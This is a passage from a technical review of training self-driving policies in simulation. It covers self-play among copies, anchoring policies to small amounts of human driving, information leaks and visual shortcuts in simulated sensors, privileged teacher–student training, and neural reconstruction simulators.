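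Copies also share the policy's habits. If the policy tends to let cars from side roads go first, every car it meets in training does the same, and it can come to rely on other cars giving way. More realistic tyres or slower reactions in the simulator would not remove this artefact, because it comes from using copies of the policy as the other drivers.

### Gigaflow

Gigaflow, a simulator built by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple, runs 38,400 worlds in parallel on eight graphics cards, with up to 150 road users in each. The roads come from eight CARLA maps with 136 km of lanes in total, which the simulator stretches, skews and mirrors into 128 variants. Road users start in random places and drive to random destinations.

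The same network controls cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, which the simulator represents as boxes between 0.8 and 7 metres long. The network has six million parameters, half for choosing actions and half for predicting returns.

The reward has nine terms. Some reward reaching waypoints and destinations, and others penalise events such as collisions, leaving the road and crossing a red stop line. As in the Tartu study, most of the weights vary at random between drivers. The collision weight, for example, ranges from 0 to 3. The network is not given the weights or destinations of the cars around it, so it has to cope with drivers who may run a red light or, occasionally, come towards it on the wrong side. For testing, the developers choose weights that produce a careful driver.

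Some simulated drivers are designed to drive badly. Up to 5 per cent occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply at random moments. The simulator leaves these drivers' experience out of the training data, so the network learns to drive among them without learning their behaviour.

A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. At the published cost of less than $5 per million km, a run costs less than $8,000. Most of this driving is uneventful, so the training algorithm discards about 80 per cent of the steps and keeps those that went noticeably better or worse than the network predicted.

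As crashes became rare, bugs in the simulator came to cause most of those that remained. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of the failures and fixed the code. The simulator had counted some cars as leaving the road when they crossed gaps between neighbouring lanes. These gaps were less than a millimetre wide and existed only in the map files. The simulator now treats a point within 15 centimetres of the road surface as being on it.

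They then tested one policy on three benchmarks without any further training.

| Test | Gigaflow | Best earlier result in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA testing routes, driving score | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA LAV routes, driving score | 99 | 94 |
| CARLA Longest6 routes, driving score | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan Val14 with IDM traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax with IDM traffic, collisions | 0.43% | 4.59% |
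| Waymax with IDM traffic, off-road | 0.43% | 1.11% |

The nuPlan and Waymax results are more impressive than the CARLA result because the policy had not trained on those maps or on any human driving. In CARLA, it drove in the original versions of towns whose variants it had trained on. In all three, it was given the positions of other road users and did not have to detect them in camera images.

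These results are strong evidence that the policy did not depend on one kind of traffic. It had not trained with IDM cars or CARLA's scripted cars, and the developers attribute most of its remaining collisions to flaws in the simulators. They also attribute the gridlocks that caused a third of its infractions in CARLA to that simulator's traffic. They may be right, but a policy that has learned to clear jams with the help of copies of itself might also get stuck behind cars that never make room.

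### Three million kilometres among copies

In Gigaflow's best-known result, its policy drove over 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents, defined as any collision or departure from the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of ride-hailing in San Francisco.

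The test was much easier than the training. Each world held 50 vehicles, all with the same cautious weights. The developers removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion and restored CARLA's ordinary traffic lights. Cars made decisions 15 times a second, and each perceived vehicles as 10 centimetres larger on every side. Every vehicle was between 2 and 5.5 metres long, so there were no buses and nothing the size of a pedestrian.

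The human drivers shared the road with lorries, cyclists and drunk drivers, while the simulated ones met only copies of themselves. The 3 million km figure therefore measures how well the policy drives among its own copies. That is useful to anyone who needs stable simulated traffic, which is one use the developers propose, but it is weak evidence of how often the policy would crash among people.

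They state that all the work took place in simulation, and that nobody should make claims about real roads until the policy has been transferred to them. They also left out perception, but mentioned combining self-play with simulated camera images as a future possibility. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, 2026) reports that such training improves with scale.

### Why copies can agree on the wrong rule

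Self-play became famous in games like chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. There, a perfect strategy learned against copies is safe against any other opponent, because an opponent who plays differently can't do better. This doesn't hold for driving, where two drivers who meet at a junction both want to avoid a crash and can do so by following any rule they share.

The Tartu reward can illustrate this. Suppose a car on a main road and a car on a side road reach a junction together. Waiting three seconds delays waypoint rewards worth about 0.15. If both go, they crash at 5 metres per second, and each receives a penalty of 1.5 at the strictest setting. Each cell lists the main-road car's result first.

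| | Side-road car goes | Side-road car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Main-road car goes | −1.5, −1.5 | 0, −0.15 |
| Main-road car waits | −0.15, 0 | −0.15, −0.15, and neither has crossed |

Either car should go if the other is more than 90% likely to wait, because the expected loss from a crash is then less than 0.15. This makes two rules stable. If side-road cars always wait, main-road cars should go, and side-road cars then gain nothing by changing. The opposite rule is just as stable and earns the same total reward, so the table gives no reason to prefer the rule in the traffic code.

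Which right-of-way rule the policy learns can depend on chance early in training. If the network hesitates slightly more often on main roads, the copies on side roads learn to go first, which makes hesitating on main roads more worthwhile. The rule may also ignore the type of road and let the closer, faster or longer car go first.

Pulling out in front of main-road traffic would then count as an exploit. It earns reward because the other driver is a copy of the policy, and on a real road the policy would do better to wait. Cornelisse and colleagues point to the same problem in the cooperative card game Hanabi and the board game Diplomacy, where self-play produced conventions that worked badly with human partners.

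### Who yields in Tartu

The 63 constructed meetings in the Tartu study test this directly because the same policy drove both cars. The cars started from positions that would have led to a crash if neither had changed speed. The main-road car gave way in 59 per cent of the meetings.

That is 37 of 63, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, whereas a human driver on the main road would have expected to go first in all 63. The policy had not learned the traffic rule or its reverse. Since the cars never collided, the policy must have used some cue other than the stop lines to determine which car went first.

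Sisask and colleagues did not repeat these meetings with other drivers, so it is less clear what happens when the partner is not a copy. Some of their CARLA results are suggestive. When the Transformer tried to pass a stopped vehicle as an oncoming car approached, both cars braked and then neither moved. Two of its 15 vehicle collisions happened because it failed to yield at a four-way stop. In about 11 per cent of the 56 Waymax failures they examined, the policy entered another car's lane and was hit from the side or behind.

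A copy of the policy might have made room in any of these cases. But CARLA's cars and IDM cars are also worse than people at making room, so we can't tell from the failures how much of the fault lies with the policy. Sisask and colleagues conclude that the policy relies too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation.

### Adding half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues tried to steer self-play towards human conventions with as little human data as possible. They first trained an anchor policy by behaviour cloning on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of recorded driving from the Waymo dataset. They then trained a new policy in PufferDrive by self-play, minimising

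PPO loss + λ × average D(anchor ‖ policy),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. The average covers the situations that the new policy itself gets into. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, with nothing for lane position, comfort or right of way.

The order of the two policies inside D matters. The order used here mainly penalises the policy for neglecting what people do, and penalises it less for doing things they almost never do. In the earlier example of an exploit that demonstrators rarely used, an anchor with λ = 1 kept the policy's use of it to 0.7 per cent. With this order instead, the best policy would use it about half the time. The penalty is therefore better suited to preserving human habits than to suppressing rare exploits.

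The table shows how the policies did in 10,000 held-out Waymo scenes. In all but the last column, the other cars replayed their recorded drives. SMART is the learned traffic model from the previous section, here with additional closed-loop training.

| Policy | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Off-road | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
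| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% | 9.5% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 6.1% |

Anchoring the policy to thirty minutes of human driving, or about 200 nine-second scenes, cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. More data made little further difference. The anchored policy also had fewer than half as many at-fault collisions as SMART, which learned from the whole dataset.

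However, the anchored policies left the road about twice as often as the one trained by self-play alone. The share of scenes in which the car reached its goal without a collision or leaving the road was 96.7 per cent without human data and 96.8 per cent with 30 minutes of it. The anchor changed the kind of failure far more than the number of failures. This change may still be worthwhile, since hitting another car is usually worse than clipping the edge of the road.

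The remaining collisions also became less severe. The largest change in a car's speed on impact fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second. The paper also reports that the share of collisions above 15 miles per hour fell from 23 to 2 per cent, but the 23 per cent figure is inconsistent with the paper's average for the same crashes.

Part of the improvement comes from slower driving and has little to do with conventions. Because discounting favours early rewards, the policy without an anchor drove as fast as it could and finished its episodes in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 for the anchored one. A policy that rushes will have more collisions with any partner. The anchor corrected this flaw in the reward by slowing the policy down. The published results do not separate this effect from better coordination with people.

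### What replayed humans cannot show

Replayed cars test one kind of dependence on copies. They don't react to the policy, so a policy that pulls out and counts on the other car to brake will crash. The lower at-fault rate is therefore reasonable evidence that the anchored policy relies less on other cars to accommodate it.

A replayed driver cannot negotiate. When two people arrive at a junction together, one may creep forward while the other slows down, and each adjusts to the other. In replay, the policy's hesitation doesn't affect the other drivers, so a policy that would confuse every real driver around it could still get a perfect score, as long as it stayed out of the way.

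In another experiment, Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies against replayed cars instead of copies. These policies had at-fault collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of replayed scenes, better than any anchored policy, but collided in 0.8 to 1.2 per cent of scenes among copies. Each kind of policy did best among the partners it had trained with. The policies with the lowest at-fault collision rates in replay had therefore learned to drive among cars that never react, whereas driving on a real road requires dealing with cars that do.

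In 200 scenes chosen for their close interactions, the at-fault rate of the anchored policies rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent. Some of these crashes were probably unavoidable, because a replayed car cut in with almost no warning. Cornelisse and colleagues say they do not know how well results with replayed and IDM cars carry over to real roads.

### Earlier anchors

Two earlier systems used the same idea with different anchors. Human-Regularized PPO (HR-PPO), which Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky published in 2024, also pulled self-play towards a cloned policy. Its simulator ran at only 2,000 steps per second, so training stopped after 140 million steps in 200 scenes, which took five days. The newer work used more than 140 times as many training steps.

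SPACeR used SMART, a model trained on about 500,000 Waymo scenes, as its anchor. SPACeR also replayed recorded pedestrians and cyclists during training. Its policy therefore learned about people from both the anchor and the replayed road users, and the results do not show how much each contributed. Cornelisse and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the policy control every road user.

### Systems that followed Gigaflow

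*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, used no human driving. It comes from Applied Intuition, the company behind SHRED. SHRED's limits on braking, cornering and steering are the same as those in Gigaflow's published equations. TerraZero keeps Gigaflow's general reward and its random weights, but replaces the altered CARLA towns with road layouts from CARLA and from Waymo and nuPlan recordings. Its driving network is smaller than Gigaflow's, at about 3.5 million parameters, and receives a simpler view of the map.

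The biggest change is in the traffic. Wu and colleagues worry that a network trained only against itself will settle into symmetrical habits, so they add scripted road users and hazards, including IDM cars, cars driven by a rule-based planner, jaywalking pedestrians, roadworks and crashed vehicles. The mix changes from one episode to the next.

On nuPlan's Val14 scenes with IDM traffic, TerraZero's policy scored 94.19 and Gigaflow's scored 93.8. The 0.39-point lead is a match, not a clear win, because TerraZero trained on nuPlan's road layouts and among IDM cars, while Gigaflow had seen neither. Scores for the same planner also vary by more than this between papers. For example, TerraZero's comparison gives CaRL 90.6 on this test, while *DriveZero* gives it 93.1.

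TerraZero scored 70.9 on InterPlan, a benchmark that adds roadworks, accidents and jaywalkers to nuPlan scenes, while the next best planner scored 63.7. Wu and colleagues attribute this lead to the scripted hazards in training, which closely resemble those in the test. The result is good evidence that practising with hazards helps, but weaker evidence that the policy would handle hazards nobody had scripted. Adding IDM cars also brings back a fixed driver model that the policy can exploit, which self-play had removed, although a policy that meets several kinds of driver gains less from exploiting one.

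They also compared how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, using Waymo's Sim Agents Challenge. The challenge scores the match in speeds, distances between vehicles and similar quantities, with higher scores for closer matches. They took the other systems' results from the SPACeR paper. CAT-K is a version of SMART with additional closed-loop training.

| Method | Use of human driving | Realism, vehicles | Realism, pedestrians and cyclists | Vehicle collisions |
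|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with a simple reward | None | 0.710 | 0.648 | 3.8% |
| HR-PPO | Cloned anchor | 0.716 | 0.668 | 4.4% |
| SPACeR | SMART as anchor | 0.741 | 0.729 | 3.6% |
| TerraZero | None | 0.740 | 0.688 | 0.6% |
| CAT-K | Direct imitation | 0.766 | Not given | 6.0% |

Training with a detailed reward and varied traffic made vehicles behave as much like human drivers as SPACeR's anchor did, but the anchor worked clearly better for pedestrians and cyclists. This is probably because lanes and speed limits determine much of how a simulated car should behave, while a road map contains little information about when a pedestrian should cross. HR-PPO barely improved on self-play alone.

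The score is a rough guide to conventions. In an earlier edition of the same challenge, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues added small random errors to every position to mimic the sensor noise in the recordings, which raised Gigaflow's score by two points. The added errors make no difference to how a car drives, but they changed the score by more than the 0.013 by which TerraZero later beat Gigaflow.

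The Tartu policies are the least successful of these attempts to follow Gigaflow, and they had far less training. The Transformer trained for about 18 billion steps, compared with Gigaflow's trillion. In one of Gigaflow's own tests, where a blockage forces several lanes to merge into one, cars in the far lane still failed fairly often after 10 billion steps and succeeded reliably only after 100 billion. But the Deep Sets policy trained for about 200 billion steps and did not do better overall, so too little training cannot be the whole explanation. The unfamiliar CARLA maps may also have mattered.

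### Rewards, variety or human data

Cornelisse and colleagues argue that designing rewards by hand is slow and brittle. Parts of Gigaflow support their point. For example, it limits red lights to ten seconds in training, because discounting gives later rewards less weight and a longer wait might make it worth running the light. Designers don't have to foresee this problem if they use an anchor, because people in the recordings already wait at red lights.

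A reward works better than the anchor when the rule is clear. Crossing a stop line on red is easy to define, and the penalty applies even in situations that no recording contains. Thirty minutes of driving may include no fire engines and very few near-misses, so the anchor's output in those situations is little better than a guess. PufferDrive, as Cornelisse and colleagues used it, is also poorly suited to learning about traffic signals, because the reward does not include them.

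Random reward weights help with a different problem by keeping the policy from relying on every driver being as careful as it is, and Gigaflow's benchmark results suggest that this works. But they can only vary what the reward already measures. The Tartu policies trained among drivers with widely different weights and still did not learn who has priority, because none of the weights concerned priority.

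Variety among the drivers also has a limit, because a policy can learn to expect reckless driving and still be unable to avoid it. In the last part of the Tartu training, 49 per cent of collisions involved at least one car with a collision weight below 0.1, although random pairing would put such a car in only 19 per cent of pairs. The other driver's caution made little difference.

As a compromise, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest training without human data and then choosing the reward weights that make the policy drive most like a recorded person. This would need very little data, because only twelve weights have to be adjusted. It could find the right following distance or cornering speed, but it could not teach a priority rule that the policy had never learned.

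Human data therefore looks like the better option for yielding, at least until someone can define yielding. A useful experiment would be to repeat the 63 Tartu meetings with an anchored policy, and then with a person driving one of the cars in a simulator. The anchor would have to come from Estonian driving data. Many of Tartu's residential junctions have no signs and give priority to the car on the right, and a policy is unlikely to learn this rule from recordings of six American cities. Half an hour of local driving is easy to record, but it may contain only a few meetings in which someone has to give way.

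## Simulating sensors: visual shortcuts and leaked information

Gigaflow's policy and the Tartu policies read the positions of other road users straight from the simulator. A real car has to work these out from cameras, lidar and radar, so developers eventually need a policy that drives from sensor data. Training one in simulation can go wrong in two ways.

A policy takes a visual shortcut when it responds to something that only rendered images contain. If a simulator has a fixed set of car models, a policy can learn to recognise those models rather than cars in general. A repeated texture may indicate an approaching junction, and simulated lidar without noise may show cleaner edges than a real scanner. On a real road the cue is missing, and the policy may not respond.

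A leak occurs when a policy benefits from information that no real sensor could supply, such as the exact speed of a distant car, a pedestrian behind a wall or the internal state of a traffic light. The policy may receive this information directly or learn from a teacher that does. Better graphics can remove a visual shortcut but not a leak, because rendering a wall more realistically doesn't stop the policy from receiving information about who is behind it.

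### Steering at the next route point

One leak in CARLA came from its navigation. CARLA describes a route as a list of target points, which lie in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. In 2023, policies trained by imitation were completing long CARLA routes with little sign of compounding error, even though their developers had not trained them to recover from mistakes. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) traced this success to the target points.

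They trained two versions of TransFuser, a policy that drives from camera images and lidar. One received the next target point, and the other only a command such as "turn right at the next intersection". They also tried teaching the second version to recover, using images from an extra camera that they shifted and rotated at random. They tested the policies on 16 routes in two towns absent from the training data.

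| Route information | Route completed | Route deviations per km | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 56% | 0.86 | 32 |
| Command, with recovery training | 54% | 0.99 | 35 |
| Target point | 84% | 0 | 39 |

To see how the target points helped, the researchers forced cars out of their lanes. The policies had not encountered this in training, and their planned paths bent towards the nearest target point. In the training data the expert always drives through the target points, so heading for the next one is nearly always correct. Reaching it returns the car to the centre of the lane and removes its accumulated steering error. The policies were therefore relying on an accurate lane map, although they were not given one as an input.

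Steering straight at the next point works only when the point is close or the road is straight. If a car is one metre to the side of the lane centre and the point is 10 metres ahead, steering at the point turns the car by about 6 degrees, which is sensible. If the car is 10 metres before a right-angle bend and the point is 20 metres beyond it, a straight line to the point passes almost 9 metres inside the corner. Jaeger and colleagues show TransFuser and another policy, TCP, cutting turns this way at night and driving into the oncoming lane.

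TransFuser also predicts a map of the surrounding road. This map was fairly accurate in the scene where TransFuser cut the corner, but the planning part of the network did not use that information. The researchers suspected that the cause was a step that averaged the image features over all positions, which discards where things are. Replacing it with a transformer decoder, which keeps the positions, raised route completion from 84 to 93 per cent and roughly halved collisions with static objects. Adding recovery training reduced those collisions by another factor of five.

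These policies learned by imitation. Reinforcement learning would discourage a policy from cutting corners, at least where that led to crashes, but not from using the points to find the lane centre, because in CARLA the points are always in the right place.

### An expert limited to what the learner can see

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) found that a later version of TransFuser still failed in two ways, despite the better decoder. When the target point was far away or in an unusual position, such as behind the car in a roundabout, the model failed to plan a coherent path. When the point was in the next lane, the car steered sharply towards it and ignored the traffic.

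The training data also contained leaks. The policy learned from PDM-Lite, the rule-based CARLA expert, which receives the exact position and motion of every road user. PDM-Lite brakes for vehicles that the policy's cameras cannot show, and it passes others with margins that are safe only for a driver that knows their exact speeds.

Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the expert so that it ignores road users and traffic lights outside the learner's camera view. It slows down at night and in heavy rain, brakes for visible hazards nearby even if it does not predict a collision, and treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when it turns across their path. The learner does not receive the speed limit, so the expert also drives no faster than nearby traffic typically does.

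The table gives driving scores after each change, with the amount of training data held constant. Routes are about 2 km long in Longest6 v2 and about 150 metres long in Bench2Drive.

| Cumulative changes | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Expert limited to what the learner can perceive | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point processed together with the scene | 40.7 | 87.3 |
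| Three target points instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |

Limiting the expert brought the largest gain on long routes, although the new expert drove no better than the old one. With the car and its sensors unchanged, the policy learned more from demonstrations in which its own sensor data could account for the expert's actions.

The second change removed a small network at the end of the planner. This network received the target point after the rest of the planner had processed the scene, and adjusted the path but not the speed. A car that had left its route could therefore swerve towards the point at a speed suited to driving straight. The third change gave the policy the previous, current and next target points, which makes a lane change easier to tell from a bend. This change had a clear effect on Bench2Drive, but its effect on Longest6 v2 was smaller than the variation between training runs.

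With the weaker bias, cars deviated from their routes more often because they no longer steered back to the next target point after a mistake. This fits the explanation from 2023, since removing a leak also removes any benefit it provided. With more data and more sensors, the final policy scored 62 on Longest6 v2, compared with 73 for the expert. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the limits of behaviour cloning.

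KE:SAI goes further and withholds the target points for most of training, which has three stages and takes less than a day on eight graphics cards. The network first learns to interpret camera images. A planner then learns to drive without any target points. In the last stage, the planner receives up to three of them, 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead, but training drops each point with a probability of 91 per cent. All three are missing in 0.91³, or about 75 per cent, of the examples, so the planner still has to find the road in the images.

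Without a target point, the planner has no information about which way to go at a fork. A standard regression loss would then favour the average of the two correct paths, which runs between them. The recipe avoids this by using a diffusion planner, which can learn both paths and output one. KE:SAI reports that, for the same amount of computation, adding target points late works better than providing them from the start. The policy learned from about 1,800 hours of mostly real driving, so policies can be prone to following the points outside CARLA too.

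### Demonstrators who see more than the learner

Imitation can fail even if the demonstrator drives perfectly. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a maze. The expert can see the goal from anywhere and walks straight to it, but the learner sees only the squares around itself. The learner would have to explore to find the goal, and the expert never demonstrates exploring. A learner that copied this expert did badly however long it trained, but copying worked when the expert had the same narrow view as the learner.

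They then tried the same idea with human driving in Waymax. They hid everything more than 4 or 6 metres from the learner's car, or shifted the car's perceived position by a random error with a standard deviation of 3 metres. For each view, they compared behaviour cloning with a mixture of cloning and PPO. The PPO reward subtracted 1 for every step in a collision and 1 for every step off the road.

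| What the learner perceives | Collisions: cloning | Collisions: cloning and reward | Off-road: cloning | Off-road: cloning and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole scene | 22.2% | 21.2% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| The whole scene, position shifted | 22.4% | 20.9% | 9.0% | 7.2% |
| Within 6 metres | 23.6% | 23.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Within 4 metres | 24.4% | 24.5% | 7.3% | 4.2% |

The reward helped most clearly when the learner's view was limited to 4 metres. Off-road departures fell by over 40 per cent, though the car strayed slightly further from the human's path. It learned to brake hard when the edge of the road came into view, which the human drivers didn't need to do because they could see the edge sooner.

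The rest of the table is less convincing. The reward did not reduce the share of scenes with a collision at 4 metres, and it also helped the learner that saw the whole scene. Cloned policies left the road less often with a restricted view than with a full one, the opposite of what one would expect. The figures average only two training runs. The maze illustrates the mechanism well, but the driving results are weak evidence of how much it matters on the road.

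### Privileged teachers and camera-based students

Many developers now train two networks. A teacher learns to drive by reinforcement learning in an abstract simulator, with exact positions as its input. A student then learns to reproduce the teacher's driving from camera images, and only the student goes into the car.

This arrangement avoids reinforcement learning on images, partly to save computation. With camera images, each of the billions of training steps would require rendering and a pass through a large vision network. The arrangement may also prevent visual shortcuts. Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) warn in *OPTED* that long training on rendered frames increases the risk of overfitting to the simulation. The teacher never receives images, so it cannot learn to depend on textures. The student still can, but it needs far fewer rendered frames and earns no reward for exploiting them.

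The method is DAgger with a trained teacher as the expert. The student first learns from recordings of human driving, then drives through reconstructions of real streets. At each moment, software copies the scene into PufferDrive, puts the teacher in the student's position and lets the teacher drive on among replayed cars. The teacher's positions become the student's target path.

In a separate experiment, the method matched direct reinforcement learning while using about a thousandth as many simulator interactions. Both policies used abstract observations, so applying this reduction to a camera-based policy is an extrapolation.

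The method had mixed results with camera-based policies. It raised VaVAM's score from 3.9 to 37.1 per cent and cut its at-fault collisions from 18.6 to 13.5 per cent. It also raised the score of a camera-only version of TransFuser from 26.5 to 41.8 per cent, but more than doubled its at-fault collisions, from 10.2 to 23.4 per cent. This increase may be partly because the teacher leaves gaps that are safe only for a driver with exact measurements, but it must also have another cause, because fine-tuning on human driving raised the collision rate even more, to 26.0 per cent.

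The teacher's driving can also depend on information the student doesn't have. Suppose that 100 approaches to a blind corner look the same to the student's camera, and a car is hidden behind the corner in ten of them. The teacher slows to 3 metres per second in those ten and drives at 10 in the other 90. Da Col and colleagues train path-predicting students on the absolute difference from the teacher's path, which favours the median. A student trained this way would take the corner at 10 metres per second every time. A squared difference would favour the mean, 9.3. If a driver who cannot see round the corner should do 5, neither loss will produce that speed, however many examples the teacher provides, because the teacher never drives that way.

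DAgger's corrections come late in this situation. Once the hidden car comes into view, the teacher demonstrates braking, but the student may already be going too fast to stop in time.

*DriveZero* splits the work between a teacher and a student in the same way. Its teacher receives the positions of up to 96 road users and the state of the traffic lights, and drives a four-second path from each scene. The camera-only student proposes several paths, and training adjusts the one closest to the teacher's. The teacher drives towards goal points, so the developers can get several paths from one scene by changing the goals, whereas a recording of a human driver contains only one.

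The student scored 94.8 on NAVSIM's first version, the same as the human driver, and 95.3 with additional simulated data. But part of the student is trained to rank its paths using targets based on the same kind of score that NAVSIM reports, and four-second plans are a poor test of caution at blind corners. Using recorded scenes partly limits the leak, because a vehicle that the recording car never detected is also missing from the teacher's input. The teacher can still react to logged vehicles that aren't visible in the student's images.

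### Self-play from the driver's viewpoint

Self-play adds another difficulty because the simulator has to render a separate view for every car. Two projects solve this by drawing the scene as plain coloured shapes, but only one of them uses a privileged teacher.

Rowe keeps the teacher, which supplies target paths from a parallel copy of the scene in the simulator Gigapixel. Every car on the road is a student that drives from the coloured images. To move the student to real images, the developers retrain its vision network on pairs of real and simplified images and leave its planning network unchanged.

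They tested the result in HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator, against the same architecture trained on human driving.

| HUGSIM difficulty | Trained on human driving | Trained in Gigapixel |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.3 | 67.4 |
| Medium | 34.6 | 51.9 |
| Hard | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| Extreme | 32.5 | 21.6 |
| Average | 35.7 | 38.5 |

The average improved, but nearly all of the gain came from the medium scenes, and the human-trained policy did much better in the extreme ones. *DriveZero* later reported an average of 46.6.

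*Pictura* trains its policy, Alberti, without a teacher, using PPO directly on four images of 96 by 54 pixels. Rowe considers this approach too inefficient for a large network, but Alberti's vision network is small. The renderer is also fast, producing images for up to 500,000 car-steps a second, compared with 50,000 in Gigapixel on an older graphics card. Alberti trained for 50 billion steps, or about 35 million km of driving.

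The developers also trained policies on abstract observations for the same number of steps, which let them test directly for a leak. They deleted one nearby road user at a time from a scene and measured how much each policy's probability of braking changed. Across 88,000 deletions in 16 scenes, Alberti's response was smaller when the road user was harder to see and zero when it was completely hidden. The privileged policy still responded to road users that no camera could have shown.

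The same difference appeared in driving. The developers let each policy take over a car that was approaching a blind corner. When an oncoming vehicle was hidden there, Alberti approached more slowly than the privileged policy and was further away when the vehicle appeared. Alberti was just as careful when nothing was hidden there, but the privileged policy accelerated.

This exploit is dangerous. In the simulator, the privileged policy's list of cars includes those hidden round a corner, so if the list shows none there, the road is clear. On a real car, the list would also show none when a car was hidden, and the policy would accelerate towards it. The policy could have slowed down in training, but the simulator didn't reward this caution because the complete list made it unnecessary.

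Driving from images made other things harder. The table compares Alberti with the policy that receives all the information and with one that lacks other cars' speeds and its own position in the lane. The CARLA figures are for medium traffic.

| Measure | All abstract data | Reduced abstract data | Alberti |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, at-fault collision rate | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.060 |
| CARLA, red-light violation rate | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.058 |
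| CARLA, km per infraction | 33.5 | 27.0 | 11.6 |
| Waymo layouts, at-fault collision rate | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.006 |
| Waymo layouts, off-road rate | 0.067 | 0.143 | 0.014 |

Alberti ran red lights six times as often, probably because a traffic light covers only a few pixels in its images. Both abstract policies receive the light's exact state, even from far away, so their better result is partly due to another leak. Alberti did best on road layouts from the Waymo dataset, which none of the policies had trained on. *Pictura* attributes this to the images looking much the same in the training and Waymo layouts, while distances and speeds in the abstract data differ.

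### Changing only the picture

A simplified renderer removes textures but can add new shortcuts. In *Pictura*, each face of a vehicle has its own colour, whose brightness varies with distance, so a policy can tell from colour alone which way a car is pointing and how far away it is. Real cars have no such colour code. The developers leave transfer to real images for later work, so it is unclear how heavily Alberti relies on these colours.

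Training on rendered images can still help a network handle real ones. Nguyen and colleagues added CARLA images when training a camera-only policy for real recordings, but used them only to train perception, not driving. The policy's score rose from 85.4 to 86.4 on NAVSIM's first version and from 28.3 to 31.4 on its second. Both training runs ended with real images only, which gives the network a chance to unlearn cues that exist only in CARLA.

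To measure a visual shortcut in a policy trained by reinforcement learning, researchers would have to test the finished policy with different rendering but the same roads, traffic and physics. Any drop in performance would then come from the change in rendering. *Pictura* compares image resolutions but trains a new policy for each, so it shows how well policies learn at a given resolution, not how they cope with a change in resolution.

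Andreas Geiger presented the Fail2Drive benchmark in a September 2026 talk listed in KE:SAI's *Talks*. The benchmark contains 100 pairs of CARLA routes, with 30 objects that the tested policies had never seen and 70 new scenarios. Leading policies did much worse on the new material. They had memorised how to avoid particular obstacles and ignored unfamiliar ones.

However, those policies learned by imitation, and new scenarios change more than the images. PlanT 2.0, one of the policies that did worse, receives bounding boxes and no images, so its failures can't be visual. Alberti would be convenient for a cleaner test. Repainting every vehicle the same grey and rerunning the same scenes would show whether the policy recognises cars by their shape or by the colours the renderer gave them.

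## Training inside neural reconstructions and generative world models

Alberti's coloured blocks take little computation to draw, but a policy for a real car must handle images of real streets. Developers can use neural reconstruction or a generative world model to build a simulator that produces such images from recorded drives. Both methods are most accurate when the policy drives much as the recorded drivers did, but reinforcement learning works by trying different actions.

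### Driving through a reconstructed street

Gaussian splatting, a widely used form of neural reconstruction, represents a street as many soft blobs, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. Software renders the blobs from the recording cameras' positions, compares the result with the recorded images, and adjusts the blobs until the two match. When the policy is trained, the software renders the view from wherever the policy has driven the car.

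The recordings constrain the reconstruction only where the cameras saw the scene. If the recording car drove past the left side of a parked van, no image shows the van's right side, and blobs that looked right from the original lane may turn into streaks or holes when viewed from two metres to the side. A policy could learn to treat blur as a sign that it has left the human driver's path and steer back towards wherever the picture is sharp, but a real street provides no such cue.

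Images rendered from neural reconstructions seem good enough for driving planners when the view is close to the recorded path. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three camera-based planners on real images and on Gaussian-splatting versions of the same scenes. The planners predicted the human driver's path about equally well from either. When one of them drove the simulated car, its error grew quickly, mostly because its mistakes compounded, as is common in imitation learning. The comparison between real and rendered images covers only views from the original path, so it doesn't measure how the rendered images degrade farther away.

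*RAD* uses these reconstructions for large-scale reinforcement learning, with extra rewards for responding to dangerous events. The street looks real, but the developers still have to choose how the other cars move. In the ordinary test scenes that Lin and colleagues used, for example, the other cars move by log replay.

### Predicting the next frames

A generative world model doesn't contain an explicit street. It predicts the next camera frames from the earlier ones and the car's action. Training a policy in it repeats four steps:

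1. The policy receives the latest frames and chooses an action.
2. The world model generates the frames that should follow.
3. A reward function, often with the help of another network, scores them.
4. The generated frames join the history, and the policy chooses again.

Researchers call a stretch of driving produced this way a rollout.

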